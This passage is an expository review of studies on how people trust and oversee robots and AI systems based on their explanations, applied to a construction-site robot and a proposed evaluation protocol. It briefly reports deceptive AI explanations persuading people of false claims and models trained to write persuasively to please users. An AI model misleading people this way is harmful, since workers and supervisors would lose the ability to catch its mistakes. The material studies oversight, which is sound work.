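Chang and colleagues suggest that time pressure led to overtrust, but they did not measure whether the trust was excessive, and trust ended slightly below its level after the first session. Everyone also seems to have done the sessions in the same order, so trust may have recovered because the drones stopped hitting people, and practice may have reduced the need to look at them. The loss of attention is more worrying than the return of trust. People who trusted the drones less after the accidents than at the start looked at them 12.5 times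 in the last session, about as often as everyone else (11.6). A bad experience with r1 therefore does not guarantee that a worker will watch it when she is in a hurry.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) studied whether an apology restores trust. Thirty university participants worked with a real four-legged robot. The robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall and counted the bricks left in a store. After a success, it showed a happy face. After a staged failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, after each event.

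| Task | Trust after success | After failure | After apology | Share of lost trust regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

An apology followed every failure, so some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time rather than the apology. Ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication recovered most, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. That seems reasonable, because an apology isn't evidence that the next delivery will succeed.

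Admitting a fault may do about as much for trust as explaining it. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Afterwards the robot carried on in silence, admitted that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault. If it named a misplaced or missed piece, it also corrected the mistake. After these two faults, people trusted the robot more if it admitted or explained the problem than if it stayed silent, and the difference between admitting and explaining was not significant. Neither response made a significant difference after a freeze. When software can't determine why r1 failed, it can therefore report the failure without giving a cause, since inventing one would do little for trust.

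Promises are riskier. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure. If r1 has the wrong pipe fitting, telling the worker "it will work this time" would be a mistake. Her low trust would be justified, and restoring it would make her less safe.

Researchers staged all of these failures. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that much of the research on trust in robots relies on scripted behaviour, simulations or robots that a hidden person controls. Real failures on a site will be less clear-cut, and workers may disagree about whether one has happened.

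### Mistakes people can see

*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) studied wrong explanations separately from bad driving. In the study, 232 people watched videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove identically and correctly in all three versions of each scene, and only the explanation differed. One explanation was accurate, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the wrong reason, and the third misstated both the action and the reason.

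| Explanation | Would rely on the car | Confidence in its driving (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 37% | 5.2 |
| Wrong reason | 24% | 3.7 |
| Wrong action and reason | 16% | 2.8 |

Viewers lost confidence in the driving even though it had not changed. The effect may be smaller outside the experiment, because its viewers saw both an accurate and a false explanation of the same scene and could easily compare them. But a similar reaction on a construction site could be dangerous. A supervisor who walks through the corridor and then reads that it is closed may also doubt the accurate message telling her to keep a crew out of room D.

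However, people don't always trust their own account when a robot disagrees with it. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot and assume the person had forgotten or overlooked something, whether the robot gave little or a lot of information about itself. A supervisor who remembers the corridor being open an hour ago might likewise doubt her memory, though she would probably trust her eyes if she were standing in it.

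### Mistakes people can't check

An explanation's length can mislead people who have only the text to judge by. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a language model's answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

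The study measured this ability as the chance that a person rates a right answer higher than a wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. The models' internal probabilities, which participants didn't see, scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the usual explanations did not convey.

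In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. Reading the model's explanation of its first answer raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

Two larger experiments measured how often people agreed with right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave school leavers problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with 25 people in each group. Half of the answers in each experiment were wrong.

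| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| | Reasons for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| | Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% |

One-sided explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources and reasons on both sides helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Palod and colleagues' result is less certain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

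Explanations can also discourage questions. When Kim and colleagues showed people a wrong answer without sources, 65% said they were likely to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one. On a building site, workers' questions are one of the few ways to find a mistake in the site file.

People are more careful when an explanation contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, and with 70% when it contradicted itself. Software that edits explanations to read smoothly could therefore remove a useful warning sign. It would be better to withhold the explanation and find out which statement is false.

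Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested deliberately false explanations on 1,192 people (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, 2024). Wrongly labelling a false headline as true raised belief in it by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, and adding an explanation written by GPT-3 raised it by a further 0.3. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic were no less affected. Explanations whose reasons did not support the conclusion were less convincing.

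Danry and colleagues selected the false explanations for quality, so their results concern unusually persuasive text. But a reason that a language model invents by mistake, such as that robots are more precise, can also support the conclusion, so readers may have no cause to doubt it.

Explanations on a site should also be right far more often than half the time, which changes the balance between caution and convenience. Suppose 95 of every 100 messages are right, and workers agree with them at the rates Palod and colleagues found. Switching from one-sided reasons to reasons for and against would have two effects:

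- fewer wrong messages accepted: 5 × (0.580 − 0.469) ≈ 0.6
- fewer right messages accepted: 95 × (0.740 − 0.677) ≈ 6.0

The switch would therefore be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong message did about eleven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is easily true of a message about whether a room is safe to enter, but may not be true of one about a small difference in cost. The figure is only a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently if mistakes were this rare.

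### When an explanation makes checking easier

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people rely too much on AI partly because checking its answers takes effort. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard answer easier to check.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the benefit of explanations depends on the task. In one experiment, 27 people worked on visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49%.

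Another experiment used verbal logic problems, with 20 people in each group. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also read a language model's explanation corrected 47.5%. They also agreed with more of its right answers (89% compared with 63%). This is probably because readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the text of the problem, which is harder to do with a description of a pattern. But the explanations came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic problems, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

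An experiment with robot plans also supports explanations, but only weakly. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Half of GPT-4o's plans were wrong. On average, people judged 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly with an explanation and 1.52 without one. However, the explanations stated whether the plan was correct, and people read them before judging it. The result shows that people can use a correct verdict they are given, but not that an explanation helps them find a mistake nobody has pointed out.

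The same experiment gives a better reason for optimism, which is that people could partly judge the plans for themselves in a task this simple. Before they learned whether the plans worked, they rated their trust at 5.7 out of 7 for a conventional planner that was always right and 4.0 for GPT-4o.

An explanation on a construction site should mention things the reader can check. A supervisor who reads "r1 is avoiding the corridor because the door is locked" can try the door, whereas "r1 is taking the best available route" gives her nothing to check.

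### How tailoring can increase the risk

COMPASS favours the styles that readers accept, but readers may prefer the most misleading text. Palod and colleagues' participants rated one-sided explanations as helpful 83% of the time, compared with 72% for explanations that gave reasons on both sides. A system that learned from those ratings would choose the one-sided text, even though it led people to accept the largest number of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues suspect that language models write so persuasively because developers train them to satisfy users.

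Chen and colleagues give a similar warning about plans. When people could ask GPT-4o to revise part of a plan, their trust tended to be higher (4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85), but they judged slightly fewer plans correctly. Neither difference was statistically significant. Asking for a change may make people think someone has checked the plan.

Shortening a message for a tired worker can also remove a warning without her knowing. For example, the message might not mention that r1 may stop and start again. Each job in room D has a 5% chance of such a retry, so if jobs are independent, she has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing none in ten jobs. She would then have no reason to reject the short version, and accepting it would make the software more likely to choose it again.

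Workers can also notice a false statement sooner when the explanation is short. They can check "r1 is in room D" at a glance, but may never find the same mistake in a paragraph about costs and routes. The driving study used short explanations, and viewers reacted strongly to the false ones.

Shorter explanations are not always safer, though. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who thought they could solve a problem with more time judged 52% of answers correctly when they saw a short summary of the model's reasoning. That compares with 61% to 64% for the other kinds of explanation and 47% for no explanation. A person who half understands a topic may find a short summary convincing but lack the detail to check it. Many people on a construction site are in this position, such as a supervisor who knows plumbing but not planning software.

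### What reduces overreliance

Stating uncertainty helps people recognise doubtful answers, but doesn't necessarily help them decide what to do. Steyvers and colleagues found that phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence. They then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers judged the model's reliability better in these cases, but their own answers were no more accurate. Cohen and colleagues likewise found no significant gain in accuracy from showing the AI's probabilities.

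Stating uncertainty may be more useful on a construction site than in these experiments, because a worker who doubts that r1 has finished can wait or ask, while someone who doubts a quiz answer may not have a better one. The explanation should also tell the worker what to do, as in "r1 may not have finished, so stay out until the operator confirms that it has."

**Asking for the person's own judgement first** makes it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and could then change theirs. They still accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly and 8% when their trust was lower. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), summarising earlier research, adds that such methods reduce overreliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on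 AI. People may reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

Still, a supervisor could easily estimate when room D will be free before she sees the planner's forecast. If the two differed widely, she would have a reason to check both. A worker with two seconds to get out of the way has no time to make such an estimate.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried a ten-second pause before people could accept the AI's advice. On science questions, the pause reduced overreliance when trust was high. Such a pause would suit plan approval, but it should never delay a warning or a stop.

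Giving people reasons against an AI's recommendation may also reduce overreliance. When a person's trust was above 8 out of 10, Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI add one or two reasons why its recommendation might be wrong. This reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Showing such reasons every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

However, participants had to report their trust after every decision, which workers are unlikely to do all day. The researchers could not estimate trust well from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, while a supervisor may not find out for days whether the plan was good. A site could instead choose when to show reasons against a message based on how much harm a mistake would do, which doesn't require estimating anyone's trust.

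**Showing what would change the plan** is a practical way to give such reasons. A message might read: "r1 is charging in room B because the floor in room G was still wet at 7:00. If it is dry now, r1 could charge there." The supervisor learns which fact the detour depends on and where to check it. None of these experiments tested this kind of message on a site, so the best evidence is indirect.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest putting the fact in the message itself, not only in a source that people have to open. Sources helped, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though people who check sources may be more careful anyway. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people remained overconfident in their wrong judgements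 even when they received evidence or explanations.

**A stop control that doesn't depend on the explanation** is necessary because all these methods leave many mistakes undetected. Even when they saw reasons on both sides, Palod and colleagues' participants accepted 47% of wrong answers. People in Cohen and colleagues' most successful group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The need for a separate stop is inferred from these failure rates, not from an experiment with stop buttons.

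A worker should be able to stop robot r1 without opening a message or giving a reason. The screen shouldn't show a prompt like "Are you sure? r1 is only retrying", because a persuasive but false message could keep her from stopping the robot. A false message might also lead her into r1's path before she sees any danger, so the robot's sensors must stop it when a person is in the way, regardless of the message.

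## Testing whether tailored explanations improve understanding and oversight

A separate stop control limits the harm when an explanation fails, but it doesn't show that tailoring the explanation was worth the effort. The case for tailoring depends on four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. People prefer the tailored text to a fixed one.
2. They understand the plan better after reading it.
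3. They notice bad plans more often.
4. They stop or correct a bad plan in time.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. Suppose a plan sends r1 into room D while a plasterer is still working there. A supervisor might like her summary of the plan without learning from it where r1 is going. She might know where r1 is going but forget about the plasterer, or remember him only after r1 has gone in.

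An improvement in understanding also produces a smaller improvement in oversight. Suppose 80% of supervisors understand a plan, 60% of those notice the mistake in it, and 70% of those stop the robot in time. If nobody catches the mistake without understanding the plan, 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 34% of supervisors prevent the accident. Raising understanding to 90% raises this figure to only about 38%. A gain of ten percentage points on a quiz would then lead to a gain of about four points in oversight, which is much harder to detect.

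### Liking, trust and a feeling of control

The experiment closest to construction work mainly provides evidence about trust. *Effects of Automation and Transparency on Human Psychophysiological States*, published in the Journal of Construction Engineering and Management in 2024, used software that assesses the safety of scaffolding designs. The researchers varied how much of the assessment the software automated and how openly it showed its logic. Each of four groups received a different combination. The researchers measured trust, mental workload and situation awareness with questionnaires and EEG. Participants also rated how explainable, satisfying and usable the software was.

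Greater transparency significantly raised trust and improved people's ratings of the software. The level of automation had no significant effect on any measure, though the benefits of transparency tended to be clearer when automation was low. Even a simple tool may therefore need to show its logic. But more trust is an improvement only if the software is trustworthy, and the researchers measured how well people thought it performed, not how many unsafe designs they found. The experiment also varied how much the software revealed without tailoring the content to each reader.

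Showing people a robot's plan may achieve little if they can't do anything with it. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people to have a two-armed robot set a table, prepare a snack or clear a table. People described the task in ordinary language, a language model turned the description into a plan, and a simulation showed the result before the real robot moved. Each person did one task with three versions of the interface. One hid the plan, one listed its main steps, and one let people expand the steps, play them one at a time and edit them.

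People felt more in control with the editable plan than with no plan (3.50 vs. 3.15 out of 5) and found the robot more transparent (4.77 vs. 4.34 out of 7). The plain list did not differ significantly from the other two versions on either measure. A plumber who can read r1's plan but can't change it is in a similar position to the people who had the plain list.

The editable plan also had a higher workload score than the plain list (37.9 versus 29.9), but the difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task. Task success did not differ significantly between the three versions. This matters for oversight because people usually had to revise the plan several times to get what they wanted, and seeing its steps did not measurably help them succeed. However, they could watch the simulation in every version, so they may have spotted most of the mistakes there.

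Satisfaction ratings can miss differences between explanations. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people made a series of choices with no explanation, a placebic explanation (one that sounds like a reason but contains no useful information) or an actionable explanation (one that helps a person decide what to do). In the test after a practice round, the average error per choice was 2.87 with no explanation, 3.05 with the placebic one and 2.52 with the actionable one. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice round or in their ratings of how well the agent explained itself. Vázquez and colleagues asked readers to rate COMPASS's texts and to identify their style or intended audience, but did not test whether the readers understood the plan.

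### Whether people understand more

Robrecht, Kopp and a co-author compared adaptive and fixed explanations in *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026). Their software explained the board game Quarto! to 199 people online. There were three versions:

- The fixed version stated each fact once and accepted no feedback.
- The knowledge-adaptive version let people click a positive or negative smiley or type a question. It used their feedback to track which facts they had understood, and repeated or expanded on the others.
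- The fully adaptive version also estimated the person's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and willingness to take part. For example, it was more likely to repeat a fact to an inattentive person, and to offer an attentive one a comparison with another game.

Everyone then took a test on the rules and on situations in the game. The fully adaptive group scored significantly higher than the fixed group, by a little under half a standard deviation. The knowledge-adaptive group scored between the two and did not differ significantly from either. Robrecht and colleagues conclude that the extra estimates made the explanation more effective, but their results don't establish this because the two adaptive groups did not differ significantly.

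The adaptive explanations took about 146 turns, compared with 80 for the fixed explanation. People who received them got more repetition and more examples, and could ask questions. Any of these could have raised their scores, even if the explanations didn't fit the individual well. A stricter comparison would replay one person's adaptive explanation to someone else. People were no more satisfied overall with the adaptive explanations, and they found the fixed one more consistent.

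Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) report a much larger benefit in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, a study of a program that gives students hints while they learn an algorithm. They recruited only students who scored low on both conscientiousness and need for cognition, the inclination to take on demanding mental tasks. Earlier work suggested that such students ignore explanations that would help them. In the original version of the program, students had to click a button to see the explanation. In the personalised version, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and a message encouraged students who closed it within 27 seconds to keep reading.

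The analysis excluded outliers and students whose eye-tracking data was lost. The 16 remaining students in the personalised group looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for the 14 in the other group. The personalised group's learning gain was 0.7 of the largest gain possible, compared with 0.2 for the other group. That is a surprisingly large effect for opening a page automatically, and a study this small needs repeating. The personalised group also tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

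Every student in the experiment had the traits that the personalised version was designed for, so the experiment can't show whether opening the page automatically would help other students just as much. If it did, it would simply be a better design for all students. An earlier study of the same program, *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), gives some reason to think the fit matters, because it found that explanations improved learning for students low in conscientiousness but not for those high in it.

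Munduku and Negre came closer to isolating the effect of fit in their study of recommendations. They used the same rule to order sentences by a participant's own profile and by another participant's, which was based on that other person's earlier answers. People answered 86.5% of the questions correctly when the order followed their own profile and 66.0% when it followed someone else's. Both orders used the same sentences, so differences in length or wording can't explain the gap. This is good evidence that fit can matter, but the questions were about outings rather than robots.

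Other experiments found no benefit. Matarese (2023), in *XAI in HRI*, had people learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant without telling them its rules. They could ask an expert assistant what it would do and why. Fixed explanations named the most important factors in the assistant's decision. Adaptive ones explained why the assistant preferred its own choice to the person's foil, the action they had just proposed. Of the 42 people with an assistant, half worked with a voice on a computer and half with iCub, a humanoid robot.

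Adaptive explanations did not improve test scores with either assistant. Each combination of assistant and explanation had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Ten others who learned alone caused more faults in the plant during training but did better on the test than those who had help. Matarese suggests that the expert assistants kept people from exploring. *Let people fail!* (2024), a paper on the same experiment, reports that people who used the computer assistant acted faster with adaptive explanations but did not learn more.

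The thesis also describes an experiment in which 22 people played Connect 4 with the robot iCub. Explanations based on the player and robot's shared experience made iCub more persuasive than ordinary explanations did, especially to weaker players. If a tailored explanation persuades people without teaching them anything, oversight gets worse whenever the robot is wrong.

Other research has also found mixed results. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) cites research in which adaptive explanations did not consistently improve understanding more than fixed ones. It also notes that interactive explanations can improve understanding but take more time and leave people less satisfied.

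### Fewer mistakes and slower responses

In *Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks*, Groß, Richter and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that adapted its spoken help to people's attention and understanding. Thirty people used a touchscreen to prepare medication for imaginary patients, with help from the robot, a small humanoid called NAO. Each person did 20 tasks, such as deciding whether to break or crush a pill.

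For half the participants, the robot always gave a plain instruction, such as "Crush the pill." For the others, it estimated their state from where they looked just before the instruction, how well they had done so far, and what kind of help they had already received. It could then add a contrast ("Do not break the pill, crush it"), mention only the wrong action, or hesitate with an "mhm" to give them time to think.

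The adaptive group made 86 errors, 23% fewer than the other group's 112. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), which means chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5% of the time. The adaptive group also tended to respond more slowly (p = 0.056). The table shows the error rates for four of the states the software estimated.

| Estimated state | What the adaptive robot said | Errors with plain help | Errors with adaptive help |
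|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged, on the right track | Plain instruction | 34% | 20% |
| Engaged, but mistaken | Contrast | 41% | 29% |
| Unfocused | Contrast with a hesitation | 38% | 26% |
| Distracted and mistaken | Only the wrong action | 35% | 38% |

The improvement of 14 percentage points among engaged people who were on the right track is puzzling, because both robots gave them the same plain instruction. Earlier adaptive help may have carried over, or the adaptive group may have been better at the task. Since a gap this large appeared without any difference in the instruction, the 12-point gaps in the next two rows are weak evidence that adding a contrast helped.

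The robot's instructions were always correct, so the experiment measured people's own mistakes and did not test whether they would catch the robot's. The slower responses would do no harm when someone is choosing between two tools, but on a building site a similar delay could endanger a worker behind a reversing robot.

Silva and colleagues tested whether people noticed bad advice from a simulated car, and people accepted less of it under the balanced rule than under the rule that followed their preferences. However, the researchers had taught the drivers that a suggestion was wrong if the car gave an irrelevant reason for it, such as the weather. A construction plan with the wrong room has no such sign. The balanced rule also did better than choosing forms at random, but not better than using sentences every time, so it may have helped mainly by avoiding the less effective forms.

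None of these experiments tested whether a tailored explanation helps someone stop a robot in time. Schroder and colleagues gave people up to ten minutes to plan a task. The drone assistant for bricklayers helped people notice a hazard sooner, but the reported results don't cover whether they got out of the way.

None of these comparisons of tailored and fixed explanations included site workers either. Most participants were students or people recruited online. Site workers might do better because they know the building and its hazards, or worse because they have to read messages amid noise and dust at the end of a shift.

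### A test procedure for a building site

A site could fill this gap by having its own workers, supervisors and safety managers check plans in a simulator. Researchers would randomly assign people in each role to one of four groups.

| Group | What they read | What comparing it with the tailored group shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | The text that the software chooses for them | – |
| Fixed | The best single text for their role | Whether tailoring beats a good default |
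| User-chosen | A text whose length and format they pick themselves | Whether estimating a reader's state beats asking |
| Mismatched | The text that the software chose for someone else in the same role | Whether the fit to the reader matters |

The mismatched group helps show whether a benefit comes from tailoring or only from shorter texts. Suppose the software gives 30 words to tired workers and 120 to alert ones, while the fixed text has 120 words. If the tailored group does better than the fixed group, the reason may be that short texts are better for everyone. The mismatched group receives the same texts as the tailored group, but each text goes to the wrong person, so the average length, tone and format are identical and only the fit differs. If the tailored and mismatched groups do equally well, the software's estimates of its readers add no benefit.

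To compare matched and mismatched explanations, the researchers have to pair people for whom the software chose different texts. If such pairs are hard to find, the software is giving nearly everyone in the role the same text, and the site can use that text without estimating anything. Every version, including the mismatched ones, should keep the warning that r1 may stop and start again.

The fixed text has to be good, because comparing tailored explanations with a poor one would exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. A fifth group could see only the plan and its chance of success. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explaining individual predictions did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them the AI's confidence, so even a good explanation may add little.

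The researchers would then plant mistakes in some of the plans and in some of the explanations.

| | Accurate explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Good plan** | r1 works in room D, as the text says. The right response is to let it continue. | r1 works in D, but the text says E. The right response is to report the text. |
| **Bad plan** | r1 will enter D while a plasterer is there, and the text says when. The right response is to stop it. | r1 will enter D while a plasterer is there, but the text says that the room will be empty. The right response is to stop it. |

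Participants can't catch a bad plan with a false explanation by reading alone, so they also need something to check it against, such as a camera view of the room. The planted mistakes should have no telltale signs and should be rare, such as four in a session of 40 plans. If half of the plans were bad, people would check them more carefully than they do at work. Researchers should never plant a mistake in a plan that a real machine is about to carry out near people.

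Four measures cover understanding and oversight:

- **Prediction:** the simulator pauses, for example after a failed attempt at a pipe, and asks what r1 will do next.
- **Mistakes caught:** the share of bad plans that people stop, and the share of false explanations that they report.
- **False stops:** the share of good plans that people stop.
- **Response time:** how long people take to stop a bad plan, and whether they do so before it would cause harm.

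The researchers should look at mistakes caught and false stops together, because a nervous person can catch every bad plan by stopping everything. A standard measure of how well people tell bad plans from good ones is

d′ = z(share of bad plans stopped) − z(share of good plans stopped)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one group stops 75% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, so that d′ = 0.67 + 1.28 ≈ 1.96. Another group stops 85% of bad plans but 30% of good ones, so that d′ = 1.04 + 0.52 ≈ 1.56. The second group catches more mistakes, but only because it stops plans more readily. That may be the right habit beside an excavator, but it doesn't mean that the explanation has improved anyone's judgement.

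An average response time can also mislead, because it leaves out people who never press the button. The share of people who stop the robot before a deadline is a safer measure. If r1 would reach the plasterer after six seconds and takes one second to stop, only people who press the button within five seconds prevent an accident.

The same people should repeat the test, with new plans, at the end of a demanding shift and again after several weeks of use. A single session isn't enough, because people may read the explanations less closely as they get used to them. In a study by Bahel and colleagues, students looked at the first explanation page for between about 5 and 40 seconds on most of its first three appearances, but for 5 seconds or less from the fourth. Schroder and colleagues found that people also improve with practice, so all groups have to repeat the test. If the software learns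 from acceptance, its explanations may have changed by then too, so the researchers need to check them again for missing warnings.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose people with the fixed text catch 60% of the planted mistakes, and the site wants to know whether tailoring raises this to 75%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. At the 5% significance level, the test would find a difference 5% of the time even if there were none. With p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.75 and an average p̄ of 0.675, the number of people per group is

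n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 152

Here each person sees one planted mistake. With 15 people per group, as in Groß and colleagues' study, the chance of detecting this rise would be about 14%.

Four groups of 152 make 608 people. Comparing the tailored group with each of the other three takes three tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by three, which increases the required sample to about 203 people per group.

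Showing each person several mistakes reduces the number again, though not in proportion, because someone who misses one mistake is more likely to miss the next. With m mistakes per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number is multiplied by

(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

For four mistakes and a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.475, so about 97 people per group are enough, or 388 in total. The correlation is a guess, which a small pilot study could replace with an estimate.

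Testing people again after several weeks requires more participants at the start, because some will leave. In Chan and colleagues' study, only 50 of the 83 people who completed the first stage also completed the last. With similar losses, each group would have to start with about 162 people. Few sites employ that many in one role, so several contractors would probably have to run the test together.

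Showing that the fixed text is just as good would take an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would accept. A smaller test that finds no significant difference would not be enough. *Beyond Satisfaction* used a limit of half a point on a seven-point scale for its ratings. A site would also need a limit for missed mistakes, which should be stricter for a worker beside a robot than for a cost manager.

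### Failures that should block use

If tailoring turns out to be no better than a fixed text, the site can use the fixed text and save itself the sensors. Low ratings aren't a reason to reject an explanation that helps people catch mistakes, unless workers dislike it so much that they stop reading it. Other failures are dangerous, and any one of these should keep the tailored explanations off the site:

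- A version omits a compulsory warning, or gives a wrong room, distance or stop instruction.
- An explanation delays the stop control or covers it on the screen.
- In any role, people with tailored texts catch fewer mistakes or stop the robot later than people with the fixed text, by more than the limit set in advance. This includes the tests at the end of a shift and after several weeks.
- People who read a false message that r1 has finished enter its area more often than people who get no message.

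Evaluators need to check the results for each role separately, because a large gain among engineers, who have hours to read, could hide a loss among nearby workers, who have only seconds.

Even if 300 randomly chosen messages all contain the warning, about 1% of all messages could still lack it (3 divided by 300, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). On a site that sends 200 messages a day, that would be two a day. Software should therefore check every message for the approved wording before sending it, even after the system has passed the test.
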